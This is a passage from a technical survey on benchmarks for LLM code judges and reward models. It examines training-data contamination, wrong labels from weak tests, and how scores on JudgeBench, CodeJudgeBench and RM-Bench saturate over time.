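| CodeJudgeBench, test writing | Known correct outputs | No, because there are no programs to compare |
| CodePrefBench, correctness | Tests and a human-written solution | Only roughly, because people wrote the correct programs and LLMs the wrong ones |
| Themis-CodeRewardBench, contest programs and exercises | Mostly tests and known bugs | Only roughly, because most pairs are two versions of one program |
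| Themis-CodeRewardBench, bug fixes from GitHub | The version that the project kept | No, because the task description may omit the requirement that matters |
| Themis-CodeRewardBench, other four criteria | Speed, memory use, readability or security | No |
| BigCodeReward, WebDevJudge and the pairs of Mittal and colleagues | People's preferences | No |

The code-generation part of CodeJudgeBench is the closest match, because Jiang and colleagues kept the same source of problems and still used tests. CodePrefBench's correctness section is less suitable than it looks, because a judge could score well there by recognising human-written code. JudgeBench prevents this by taking both programs from the same model.

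## Have judges seen the older benchmarks in training?

JudgeBench and CodeJudgeBench use the same task with problems from the same contest sites, but JudgeBench's problems and pairs have been public for longer. Judges might score higher on JudgeBench because their training data included some of this material. How much that would help depends on whether the data included the problems, the pairs, or both.

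### What can leak into training data?

A leak would help a judge least if it included only the problem. The judge might interpret the rules more accurately, such as whether a list can be empty, but it would not have seen either of the programs it has to compare.

Remembering a correct solution would help more, because the judge has to write its own answer first under the prompt that Jiang and colleagues took from JudgeBench. A judge that remembers a working program can trace an input through it to get the right output, then check which candidate returns the same value. It also doesn't risk writing a solution with the same mistake as the wrong candidate.

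In the earlier example about daily temperatures, program A ends with `return max(best, run)` and program B with `return best`. A judge that remembers a solution with A's last line might choose A just because it looks the same. But if the remembered solution works differently, for example by listing the days on which warming stops and measuring the gaps between them, it resembles neither program. The judge then still has to find an input such as 3, 1, 2, 5 on which B fails.

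A judge that had seen the labelled pair in training could recall the verdict itself, but only if it recognised the text of the correct program. Testers show each pair in both orders, so a judge that remembered only "the first one is better" would pick a different program each time and average 50%.

Recognising text could matter most for HumanEvalPack, whose correct programs come from the published solutions to HumanEval, a set of Python exercises public since 2021. A reward model may score the published version above the one with an inserted bug just because it has seen the published version before. This could help explain why seven reward models averaged 96% on HumanEvalPack but only 55% on programs that GPT-4o wrote for the same exercises. Remembering the exercises can't explain that gap, because both tests use the same ones. Rewriting the correct and buggy programs with new names and structure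 would help show how much familiarity matters, although variable names also affect judges for other reasons.

### Is a remembered solution enough?

*CodeJudge-Eval* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2024) argues that a judging test is harder to pass from memory than a code-writing test. A model can pass the writing test by remembering one correct solution per problem, but a judge has to assess whichever program it is given, and there are far more programs than problems. The paper notes that the contest site Codeforces had about 9,800 problems and 270 million submitted solutions, or roughly 28,000 per problem.

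Zhao, Luo and colleagues' benchmark has 1,860 programs that 16 models wrote for 457 problems. The judge sees one program at a time and chooses a label, such as "correct" or "wrong answer". The researchers also tested whether a model could judge other models' solutions to tasks it had itself solved. GPT-4o, Claude-3.5-Sonnet and GPT-3.5-Turbo each wrote correct code for 107 to 120 tasks, but correctly judged other models' solutions for 7 to 36 of those tasks.

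The gap may look larger than it is. Each problem has about four programs, and if a task counts only when the model judges all of them correctly, a judge with 80% accuracy on each program would pass only about 41% of the tasks. But on JudgeBench, all four models Tan and colleagues tested also solved more of the coding problems than they judged correctly. Being able to produce a correct solution, from memory or otherwise, was clearly not enough for those models to judge correctly.

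The argument is weaker for the reasoning models that now score above 90% on JudgeBench. They can spend a long time tracing both programs, so on some problems they may lack only a reliable reference. The argument also doesn't cover leaks of the labelled pairs. Zhao, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could deliberately train a model on all the candidate solutions.

### Reward models and RewardBench

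Tan and colleagues think contamination likely explains the very high scores on RewardBench's reasoning datasets, because developers widely train reward models on datasets such as PRM800K, a large collection of mathematical solutions with human ratings for each step. They present this as an inference and report no test of it alongside the comparison. Training on PRM800K also wouldn't reveal the answers to RewardBench's code pairs, which come from HumanEvalPack.

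The best-documented overlap involves two Skywork reward models that Tan and colleagues tested on JudgeBench. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports a warning from the RewardBench team that about 5,000 prompts in the models' training data might overlap with RewardBench. The prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset generated by Meta's Llama-3.1-405B. The RewardBench team suspected that Llama had been trained on these prompts and reproduced them when asked to write new ones. If so, a benchmark can leak into a judge's training data through synthetic data even if nobody copies it.

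Liu, Zeng and colleagues then used a script that looks for sequences of about seven or more words shared with RewardBench prompts. They ran it on their own dataset, before and after correction, and on two other popular datasets.

| Training dataset | RewardBench prompts with a match | Matching training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Skywork, original release | 673 | 5,402 |
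| Skywork, corrected release | 460 | 445 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |

Skywork's models scored higher after retraining on the corrected data, which suggests that the overlap had not inflated their earlier scores. The larger model's RewardBench average rose from 93.8% to 94.3%, and the smaller model's from 92.5% to 93.1%. In the reasoning category, which includes the code pairs, the larger model rose from 96.1% to 98.1%. Removing every remaining match made almost no further difference.

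This makes sense because the matches were between prompts. The Magpie data paired those prompts with Llama's own responses, ranked by another reward model, so the Skywork models saw some of RewardBench's questions but not its labelled pairs. Liu, Zeng and colleagues suspect that many of the removed pairs taught preferences that conflicted with RewardBench's. Each comparison uses only one retrained model, so changes of half a point mean little, but there is no sign of a large benefit from the leak.

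Developers can also fit a benchmark without training on its items, by keeping whichever data and settings raise the score. After further filtering and additions to the training data, the larger Skywork model reached 96.8%. Liu, Zeng and colleagues write that they can't tell whether scores this high reflect overfitting or a better reward model.

### How much code-benchmark material is in training data?

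Developers usually look for contamination by searching for shared runs of words or characters, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. This misses reworded problems. For example, "Find the longest stretch of rising temperatures" and "find the longest run of rising share prices" need the same program but share few words.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for such semantic duplicates in the data used for the later training stages of Olmo 3, an open model. They found duplicates of 76% of the items in a Codeforces test set and of every item in MBPP, the collection of basic Python exercises.

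The researchers also trained models on duplicates of some benchmark items and tested those models on other items from the same benchmark. Accuracy rose by up to 22 points in controlled experiments and by 10 or 11 points at realistic levels of contamination, though the effect varied between benchmarks. The gains mostly didn't carry over to similar benchmarks.

A 10-point gain would be about half the average drop from JudgeBench to CodeJudgeBench. However, these experiments measured how well models answered questions, and a judge may benefit less. JudgeBench and CodeJudgeBench also take their problems from the same three sites, so training on old contest problems could raise both scores.

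Code from real projects also ends up in training data. *BenchChecker* (2026) tested whether models had been trained on the repositories used in SWE-bench Verified and Multi-SWE-bench, two benchmarks for fixing bugs. Outsiders can't inspect the training data of closed models, so it used a statistical test. The baseline for each model came from repositories newer than the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. The test detected the repositories of both benchmarks in the training data of every closed model in the study. These models also did significantly worse on samples that *BenchChecker* classified as uncontaminated.

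The GitHub commits in Themis-CodeRewardBench date from 2019 to early 2021, so most current models could have been trained on them. To keep the benchmark's labelled commits out of training, Paul and colleagues trained their own reward models only on commits from before March 2019 and from other repositories. But they built those models on Qwen3, which may already have been trained on the files. The fixed version of a file may be more familiar to a model than the buggy one, since it stayed in the project. But AceCodeRM-32B chose the fixed version in only 43% of the commit pairs, so familiarity evidently doesn't reliably lead a model to the right choice.

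Paul and colleagues also warn that code-judging benchmarks based on contest problems, including CodeJudgeBench, may be contaminated. They cite earlier research on leaks but don't measure the effect on those benchmarks.

### How fresh is CodeJudgeBench?

CodeJudgeBench came out in July 2025, but its problems had appeared on contest sites between May 2023 and April 2025. The release date can therefore make contamination look less likely than it is. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) limits contamination by using only benchmarks released no more than a month before the base model. That rule would allow CodeJudgeBench for a model released in August 2025, even though the benchmark's oldest problems had been public for more than two years by then.

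When a developer doesn't state a model's training cutoff, *BenchChecker* assumes it was three months before the model's release. On that assumption, any model released since August 2025 could have trained on all of CodeJudgeBench's problems, and models released from late 2025 onwards could also have trained on the labelled pairs. If a 2026 judge scores 90% on CodeJudgeBench, part of its lead over 2025 judges could come from memorization.

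The six judges in the comparison of three benchmarks came out in the first half of 2025, before CodeJudgeBench, so they can't have trained on its labelled pairs. But they could have trained on most of its problems. The earliest of the six, Claude-3.7-Sonnet, was released in February 2025. With a cutoff three months earlier, it could have trained on problems from 19 of the 24 months the benchmark covers, or about 79% of the problems if they appeared at a steady rate.

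This limits how much leaked problems and solutions can explain. Suppose that all of JudgeBench's problems had leaked to Claude-3.7-Sonnet, along with 79% of CodeJudgeBench's, and that a leak raises its accuracy on a problem by g points. The difference between the benchmarks would then be

(1 − 0.79) × g = 0.21g

Even if a leak turned random guesses into perfect verdicts, g would be only 50 and the difference would be about 10 points, whereas Claude-3.7-Sonnet's score fell by 27. With a more realistic g of 20, leaks would account for about four points of that drop. They could account for more if the model's training cutoff was earlier, or if older problems leaked more thoroughly because people had more time to post solutions.

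Scores on RM-Bench are further evidence against contamination as the main cause. Its exercises come from HumanEval, so they have been public for longer than any problem in JudgeBench, and its labelled pairs have been available since October 2024. If contamination were the main cause, the six judges should score at least as high on RM-Bench as on JudgeBench, but they average 12 points lower.

### Splitting the scores by date

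One way to separate contamination from difficulty is to compare a model's scores on problems published before and after its training cutoff. In tests of code generation, DeepSeek's models and GPT-4o did much worse on LeetCode problems that appeared after the models' release or cutoff dates, according to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers.

Newer problems don't always produce lower scores. *ReasoningWeekly* (2025) compared models' scores on word puzzles from before and after December 2024 and found no significant difference (p = 0.129), although this doesn't rule out a small effect.

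Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, used the same idea to check methods for improving generated code. For the two most accurate models in the main comparison, almost every method lowered the share of HumanEval+ problems solved, in one case by nearly ten percentage points. On problems from contests held after every model's training cutoff, no method changed the results by more than the margin of error. Kadam concludes that much of the loss is specific to HumanEval+, which is probably contaminated and nearly solved by the strongest models. Revising a remembered solution can easily make it worse, so an old benchmark may give misleading results for methods as well as models.

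A drop at the cutoff could also mean that the later problems are harder. Adding a second judge whose cutoff falls after all the problems helps to separate the two explanations. If E is the score of the judge with the early cutoff and L that of the judge with the late one, the estimated effect of contamination is

(E before − E after) − (L before − L after)

where "before" and "after" refer to the early cutoff for both judges. Suppose that the first judge falls from 85% to 70% and the second from 90% to 83%. The second judge could have seen all the problems, so its seven-point drop suggests that the later ones are harder. The remaining eight points of the first judge's drop would be the estimate for contamination. This assumes that harder problems lower both scores equally, which is doubtful when one judge is close to 100%.

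A model's training cutoff may itself be uncertain. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates it by asking the model about dated events and finding the point at which its answers get worse. One model still got full marks on 20 of 252 questions about events after its estimated cutoff, through lucky guesses or grading errors. A problem published after the cutoff may also be a reworded copy of an older one that the model saw in training.

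Small samples are another limitation. Claude-3.7-Sonnet can't have trained on problems from March or April 2025 because it was released before then. If CodeJudgeBench's 2,103 code-generation pairs were spread evenly over the 24 months, about 175 would come from those two months, and the margin of error on the model's score on them would be about seven points.

CodeJudgeBench also allows a larger comparison, because roughly 30% of the problems in its source pool were already in the release that JudgeBench used. If the six judges score 95% on JudgeBench only because they remember the problems or solutions, they should also score about 95% on the CodeJudgeBench pairs from those older problems. If those pairs make up 30% of the total, the judges would have to average about 68% on the rest to reach their overall 76%. A 27-point gap should be easy to see. If the gap is small, memory of the problems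 can't explain much of the drop.

### Building the old test again

A second approach is to build a new test set by the same method as the old one. The classic example is *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), in which Recht and colleagues collected new test images by following the original procedure for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new images, but those that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, usually by a wider margin. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder, and that years of tuning models on the old test set had not caused the drop.

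*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang et al., 2024) compared language models' scores on the popular GSM8K benchmark with their scores on GSM1k, a newly commissioned set of problems matched to GSM8K on measures such as how often people solved them. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, while many of the strongest models showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, which suggests that some had partly memorised it.

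For JudgeBench, a tester could replace one part at a time:

| New material | What the judge could no longer have seen |
|---|---|
| New GPT-4o programs for the same problems | The labelled pairs |
| New GPT-4o programs for problems published after the judge's cutoff | The problems, their solutions and the labelled pairs |

The first replacement isolates the effect of the judge's memory fairly well, because the problems and the generator stay the same. The second is harder to match to the old benchmark in difficulty. If GPT-4o had memorized solutions to some older problems, it would have solved them every time, and JudgeBench would have excluded them. It would fail more often on new problems of similar difficulty that it hadn't memorized, so some fairly easy ones would stay in. The new benchmark could then be easier than the old one for reasons unrelated to the judge's memory.

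A matched set could also miss the effect that Spiesberger and colleagues found. Training on reworded problems improved their models' scores on other items from the same benchmark, so such training could raise scores on both the old and new sets.

No code-judging benchmark appears to have a published date split or matched new set. RewardBench 2 comes close in one respect, since Malik and colleagues collected new prompts from people instead of reusing prompts from existing evaluations, but it doesn't cover code.

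Farrag repeated an earlier study on the same programs with newer models. With a prompt that asked only for a verdict, the original models rejected an average of 41.9% of the programs labelled correct, compared with 14.9% for the newer models under the same scoring. The newer models may be better judges, or they may have seen more of the programs and their solutions in training. Differences in sampling settings and system prompts may also have contributed.

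Splitting CodeJudgeBench by date should take fairly little work. LiveCodeBench records when each problem appeared, so a researcher with the judges' existing verdicts would only need to sort them by problem date. A researcher could also rerun an open model such as QwQ-32B, because its published weights, and therefore its training cutoff, stay the same.

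## How much do wrong labels lower the scores?

A judge that gives the right verdict still loses the point if the benchmark's label is wrong. Most code-judging benchmarks get their labels from tests, which can pass incorrect code or fail correct code.

### How tests mislabel programs

Weak tests let faulty programs pass. *TestJack* (2026) describes a task involving the music server Navidrome from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified. The task requires six behaviours, but the official test checks only one. An agent's solution passed even though it left out a database column that the program needs. Tests already in the repository would have caught the omission.

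Adding tests can prevent many wrong labels. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) made new test inputs by altering existing ones, and kept those on which 30 correct solutions gave the same output. This and some filtering cut the estimated false positive rate in its dataset from 62% to 4%.

Tests can also reject correct programs. Some contest problems allow several right answers, but LiveCodeBench compares a program's output with a single stored one. *GVS5H* (2026) found four problems with this flaw, in addition to eleven on LiveCodeBench's own list of errors. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) ran the tests for 122 contest problems on solutions that the dataset supplied as correct. For 35 of the problems, some of those solutions failed. One cause was test inputs that broke the problem's rules, such as a zero where the description specified a positive number.

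*CodeAssay* (2026) shows that wrong passes and wrong fails can nearly balance. An audit of its tasks found 59 with weak tests, 28 with tests for behaviour that the description didn't mention, and 7 whose reference solution failed or contradicted its own tests. After repairs, 170 of 1,890 programs (9.0%) changed label, 83 from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass.

### What a wrong label costs a judge

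Let a be the share of pairs on which a judge picks the program that really is correct, and e the share of pairs with reversed labels. The judge scores a point when both it and the label are right, or when both are wrong. If the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, then

observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 5% of a benchmark's labels are reversed, a judge with a true accuracy of 98% would score 93.2%, a loss of 4.8 points. A judge with a true accuracy of 60% would lose only one point. The loss is e(2a − 1), where e is the share of reversed labels and a is the judge's true accuracy, so more accurate judges lose more.

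However, a single error doesn't reverse a pair's label. It leaves two wrong programs or two right ones, so the pair has no valid answer. If the judge then picks either program equally often, its observed accuracy is

a(1 − e) + e/2

where e is now the share of such pairs. The 98% judge would score 95.6% if 5% of the pairs were like this. It might lose even less when both programs are wrong, because the one that passed the tests probably has the rarer bug, and a careful judge may prefer it.

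Wrong labels lower scores most on hard pairs, where they tend to be concentrated. Suppose 5% of CodeJudgeBench's 2,103 code-generation pairs, or about 105, had reversed labels. If all 105 were among the 829 hard pairs, 13% of the hard labels would be wrong, and a perfect judge would score 87% on the hard pairs and 100% on the rest. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found a similar concentration in image recognition. Human annotators judged 41% of the labels wrong in a sample from ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that models tend to misclassify.

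### Farrag's audit of "correct" programs

Farrag measured how much a judge's apparent error rate changes with improved labels. In this replication of work by Jin and Chen, six models from six vendors judged whether short programs met a written requirement. One prompt asked only for a verdict, and another also asked for an explanation and a fix. The main outcome was the false-rejection rate, the share of programs labelled correct that a judge rejects.

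The MBPP tests defined their checks but never called them, so all 533 correct versions and 252 of the buggy ones passed. When Farrag called the checks, 507 correct versions passed and no buggy ones did. The QuixBugs tests did run, but 35 of the 40 buggy programs passed them. The 533 MBPP pairs came from only 91 tasks, so some wrong labels were repeated. Eight MBPP programs labeled correct failed stronger tests, and they appeared 46 times in total.

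Farrag checked the Python programs against the strongest public tests available, added Java translations of the HumanEval exercises, and removed every program whose label failed the check or couldn't be confirmed. This left 1,036 programs, 424 of them labelled correct. But 79 of those 424 later turned out to fail on some valid input. Many of the Java programs had faults that their Python versions lacked, such as integer overflow.

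In one round of checks, Farrag found 39 more defective programs among those that at least one judge had rejected. In 29 of these cases, a judge had already named the defect.

| Labels | False rejection, verdict only | False rejection, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Audited with stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Adjudicated against the written requirements | 3.7% | 5.9% |
| Adjudicated, but a program that fails only at a numeric limit still counts as correct | 5.0% | 8.7% |

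The adjudicated labels lower both rates by almost two-thirds. The 14.9% given earlier for these judges and the matching 20.3% with explanation and fix aren't comparable with the rates in the table. They come from the Python programs as Jin and Chen released them, with every model and benchmark weighted equally and repeated programs counted each time. The difference between 14.9% and 10.6% is therefore not the effect of the audit.

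The adjudicated rates are probably a little too low, because Farrag searched for defects mainly in programs that a judge had rejected. Suppose a judge rejects 10 of 100 programs labelled correct, and six of those 10 and nine of the 90 it accepted are defective. Checking only the rejected programs leaves four false rejections among 94 programs, or 4.3%. Checking all 100 leaves four among 85, or 4.7%. The difference is small, but checking only the rejected programs also overlooks the nine defective ones that the judge accepted. Farrag therefore uses the audited labels for the main results and the adjudicated ones as a check on them.

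A wrong label can also help a judge. With the longer prompt, Claude Opus 5.5, which Farrag tested separately, rejected only 3.8% of the 424 programs, or about 16. It must have accepted at least 63 of the 79 defective ones, and each of those acceptances counted as correct under the audited labels. Better judges don't necessarily expose labeling errors, particularly when the programs fail only on extreme inputs.

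The effect on pairwise judging is probably smaller, because a program that overflows on huge numbers is still better than the same program with a bug planted in it. RewardBench's code pairs include Java versions of the same exercises, so their "correct" programs may have such faults, but the labels still identify the better program.

### Wrong patches that pass their tests

Weak tests are common for larger changes too. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, collected 11,041 patches written by 30 leading coding agents that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. They had GPT-5 write tests for the lines of code related to each fix. GPT-5 then wrote incorrect patches that still passed, and more tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the agents' patches, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

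In one task, the code had to pass a database password to another program as text. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches passed that would fail if the password were a number.

Some of the stronger tests were also flawed. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 where a new test checked for a detail of the official fix that a different but correct patch might lack. They corrected those tests before calculating the 19.8%. With the 53 tasks excluded, the tests still reject 1,683 patches, about 15% of the original total.

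SWE-bench Pro has harder tasks than SWE-bench Verified, but its tests are no better. The best agent scores only 45.9% on Pro. Under stronger tests, the average agent lost 16.5 points on Pro and 14.6 on Verified. In their conference slides, Yu and colleagues report that the stronger tests caught at least one wrong patch in 97 of 150 Pro tasks and in 251 of the 500 Verified tasks. The Pro sample included only tasks that some agent had passed, which makes its share look higher. Still, a low score on a new benchmark is not evidence that its labels are sound.

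These benchmarks test agents that write code, but if someone made response pairs from the same patches, up to a fifth of the responses labeled correct could be wrong.

### How good are LiveCodeBench's tests?

JudgeBench and CodeJudgeBench both rely on LiveCodeBench's tests, so their labels can be no more accurate than those tests. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) used a language model to write programs that generate test inputs, some random and some intended to break incorrect solutions. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) took model-written solutions that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests and submitted them to LeetCode, which has its own private tests. LeetCode rejected 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones. Some of the rejected solutions may have been correct but too slow, since contest sites also enforce time limits.

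The contest sites' own tests seem to be considerably better. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) checked 20,375 human submissions that AtCoder had accepted. They gave a coding agent each problem and one reference solution, and it wrote inputs likely to expose bugs. A vote among eight accepted solutions determined the right output for each input, and a separate program checked that the input obeyed the problem's rules. This confirmed bugs in 589 programs, or 2.9%. Using five agents raised the total to at least 906, or 4.4%.

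Those 589 programs came from 74 of the 106 problems. Most problems therefore had at least one faulty program among those accepted, but few of the accepted programs were shown to be faulty. For a benchmark that draws one accepted program per pair, the share of accepted programs that are faulty matters more than the share of problems affected. The 43.4% in *Who Judges the Judge* is a share of problems, so it makes the risk to each label look much larger than it is.

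The way benchmark builders choose problems can increase the risk, however. Let p be the chance that a generator writes a truly correct program, and m the chance that the tests miss the fault in a wrong one. The share of passing programs that are wrong is

(1 − p)m / (p + (1 − p)m)

If the tests miss 10% of wrong programs, about 1% of passing programs are wrong on a problem that the generator solves 90% of the time. That share rises to 9% on a problem it solves 50% of the time and 29% on one it solves 20% of the time. Both benchmarks drop the problems that their generator always gets right, which leaves the problems where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. CodeJudgeBench may be worse affected, because its generators' mistakes are probably subtler and tests would miss more of them.

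### Checking the labels of judge benchmarks

The most direct evidence comes from Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, who looked for wrong labels in seven benchmarks using the answers of 114 models. Item response theory, which comes from the design of exams, estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. The chance that a model of ability θ matches the recorded answer is

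P = c + (d − c) × σ(k(θ − b))

Here b is the item's difficulty, k is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The constants c and d are the chances of a match for very weak and very strong models. On a hard item with a correct label, stronger models do better and d is close to 1. If stronger models do worse, the label may be wrong. Land and Bikel fitted each item once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flagged the item if d = 0 fitted better.

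| Benchmark section | Pairs analysed | Flagged as possibly mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, reasoning (code and mathematics) | 1,120 | 4 (under 1%) |
| RM-Bench, code | 1,729 | 196 (11%) |
| JudgeBench, coding | 37 | 1 (3%) |

Flagged items need checking, because a correctly labelled item that fools only strong models would produce the same pattern. GPT-5.4 reviewed the flagged items from all seven benchmarks, weighing other models' arguments for each side, and classified about 81% as mislabelled or having no clear best answer. Land and Bikel read the most suspicious items themselves, including 114 of the RM-Bench code pairs. One JavaScript program labelled "correct" was supposed to return two counts but ended with `return (evenCount, oddCount)`, which returns only the second. The tests had missed this error. In another pair, the two responses contained the same Rust function, and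 only the surrounding text differed.

Label errors may explain much of the 12-point gap between the six reasoning judges' average scores on JudgeBench and RM-Bench. If 81% of the code flags are right and strong judges always disagree with the wrong labels, these errors would lower the judges' scores by about nine points on RM-Bench and two on JudgeBench. This upper estimate would explain more than half of the gap.

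JudgeBench's coding labels look fairly clean. One flag in 37 is consistent with a true error rate from almost zero to about 14%, but o3-mini's choices also matched the labels on all 42 pairs, which would be very unlikely if several labels were reversed. This agreement could still miss pairs in which both programs are wrong, if o3-mini chose the one with the rarer bug.

In the same analysis, wrong labels seem to raise the scores of one model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-8B. It agreed with the flagged labels on preference benchmarks 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Its developers may have trained it on some of the benchmark data or tuned it too closely to these tests.

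Nobody appears to have published an audit of CodeJudgeBench's labels. Jiang and colleagues relied only on LiveCodeBench's tests to label the code-generation pairs, whereas Tan and colleagues added a check by a second model.

### Could label errors explain the drop to CodeJudgeBench?

Even without an audit, the judges' scores set some limits on the share of bad pairs in CodeJudgeBench. The next table gives the share that would produce each judge's published score, assuming that the judge is really as accurate on CodeJudgeBench as it was on JudgeBench and that JudgeBench has no label errors.

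| Judge | Drop, in points | Reversed labels needed | Or pairs with no valid answer needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 13 | 14% | 29% |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 16 | 18% | 35% |
| QwQ-32B | 16 | 19% | 37% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 21 | 22% | 43% |
| Claude-4-Opus | 22 | 23% | 46% |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 27 | 31% | 62% |

All six judges saw the same pairs, so the share of wrong labels must be the same for each of them. If 14% of the labels were wrong, that would explain Gemini-2.5-Pro's whole drop, but it would lower Claude-3.7-Sonnet's score only from 93% to about 81%, and Claude-3.7-Sonnet scored 66%. On these assumptions, label errors can explain at most 13 of the 19 points the judges lost on average, and they explain that many only if Gemini-2.5-Pro found the newer pairs no harder than the old ones.

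The real effect is probably much smaller. If 4.4% of the "correct" programs were faulty, as in the AtCoder audit, the judges would lose about two points. At 20%, LeetCode's figure for medium problems, they would lose about nine. But JudgeBench also uses LiveCodeBench's tests, and if 20% of its pairs had no valid answer, a judge that guessed on those pairs would average at most 90%. The six judges average 95%. So either fewer than 20% of JudgeBench's pairs have no valid answer, or the judges usually pick the program that passed the tests, in which case such pairs barely lower their scores.

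Label errors could therefore cause most of the drop only if CodeJudgeBench had far more of them than JudgeBench, or more damaging ones. It probably has somewhat more, because its problems are harder and its generators are stronger. Judges and tests both miss subtle bugs more often, so wrong labels could also explain part of the 14-point gap between Claude-3.7-Sonnet's pairs and Gemini-2.5-Pro's. A reasonable guess is that label errors account for a few points of the overall drop. Claiming much more than that would require direct evidence.

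Some judges score well below 100% even when the labels have been verified. On DELULU, whose labels Erfanian and colleagues confirmed by running the code, eight judges scored between 52% and 92%.

Researchers could start an audit of CodeJudgeBench fairly simply by submitting a random sample of its "correct" programs to the original contest sites, or running them against tests like those of Xie and colleagues. They could also recheck the "incorrect" programs for answers that exact matching wrongly rejected. The sample should include pairs that the judges got right, because checking only their failures would miss the wrong labels that raised their scores.

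## What happens to a judge benchmark as it ages?

The pairs in a benchmark stay the same while judges improve. Tan and colleagues tested successive models on JudgeBench's 42 coding pairs, using the same prompt and the both-orders rule throughout, and found that scores can rise quickly.

| Judge | Model released | Coding pairs right | Coding score | Score on all 350 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 25 | 59.5% | 56.6% |
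| o1-preview | September 2024 | 36 | 85.7% | 75.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 39 | 92.9% | 73.1% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | January 2025 | 35 | 83.3% | 70.6% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | January 2025 | 39 | 92.9% | 76.6% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | January 2025 | 42 | 100% | 80.9% |

The coding score rose from 59.5% to 100% between models released less than nine months apart. All of these results appear in the paper's ICLR 2025 version, so a model had already achieved the maximum coding score when that version came out. GPT-4o's score may be a little low because it wrote the programs, but Claude-3.5-Sonnet, which didn't, scored only 64.3%.

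Longer reasoning alone raised the score, without a new model. Moving o3-mini from the lowest reasoning setting to the highest added 17 points to its coding score, but less than five points on the general-knowledge pairs, where it reached only 67.5%. A judge can find a bug by tracing a program for longer, but more reasoning can't supply a fact it never learned. This may be why the coding pairs became easy before the rest of JudgeBench did.

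### The last mistakes on JudgeBench

Newer models also score much higher on the rest of the benchmark. *JEV-as-a-Judge* reports scores on all 350 pairs for OpenAI models from 2025 and 2026: 71.7% for GPT-4.1, 88.9% for GPT-5.2, 90.9% for GPT-5.4, and 93.1% for both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6. These scores use only one order per pair, which is more lenient than the both-orders rule. GPT-6 got 41 of the 42 coding pairs right.

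A member of the JEV research team then reviewed every JudgeBench pair on which JEV or GPT-6 had been marked wrong, without seeing the labels or the verdicts. GPT-6 had been marked wrong on 24 pairs. The final decisions matched the benchmark's label on five of them and GPT-6's verdict on two. The other 17 had no clear winner, for example because both responses were acceptable.

By this count, GPT-6 made clear mistakes on only 1.4% of the benchmark. A future judge that scores 97% might be better than GPT-6, or it might just agree with more of the doubtful labels. The review was not fully independent, because one of the paper's authors settled the cases where a second review by an LLM disagreed with the first.

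### RM-Bench from 2024 to 2026

RM-Bench took longer to become easy. The best reward model that Liu and colleagues tested in October 2024 averaged 70.1% across chat, code, mathematics and safety. In autumn 2026, *JEV-as-a-Judge* tested GPT-6 and a newer Skywork reward model on a sample of 500 RM-Bench prompts, using every style pairing in both orders.

| Judge | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
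| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (2025) | 91.9% | 87.3% | 70.6% | 83.3% |
| GPT-6 (2026) | 90.3% | 91.8% | 90.1% | 90.7% |

Scores have hardly changed on easy comparisons, where the correct response is the more elaborate one. About 70% of the rise in the average from the first row to the last comes from the hard comparisons, where the incorrect response is the more elaborate one. GPT-6 scores almost the same at all three levels. Its score falls by 1.7 points from normal to hard comparisons, while the newer Skywork model's falls by almost 17.

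Results from mid-2025 fall in between. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists GPT-4o at 73.1%, Claude-3.5-Sonnet at 74.5%, and RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reward model that writes out its reasoning, at 83.9%. The paper's smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 74.4%. Nemotron-340B-Reward, with more than 500 times as many parameters, had scored 69.5% the year before.

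Scores rose more on code. The 2024 Skywork model scored 54.5% on RM-Bench's coding prompts and Nemotron-340B-Reward scored 59.4%, while GPT-6 scores 89.1% on the coding prompts in the 2026 sample. That may be close to the highest score a judge can get on these prompts. Land and Bikel's audit suggests that about 9% of the code pairs have a wrong label or no clear best answer, in which case a perfect judge would score between 91% and 95%. GPT-6's similar scores across response styles are consistent with this, because a wrong label lowers a judge's score regardless of style.

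### Why scores bunch together at the top

The formula that Land and Bikel fitted to single items also gives a rough picture of a whole benchmark. Suppose that guessing gives 50%, every label is right and all the pairs are equally difficult. A judge's expected accuracy is then

50% + 50% × σ(θ − b)

As before, θ is the judge's ability and b is the difficulty of the pairs. The curve σ equals ½ when θ = b, and the units are arbitrary. The table compares an old benchmark (b = 0) with a new one (b = 3).

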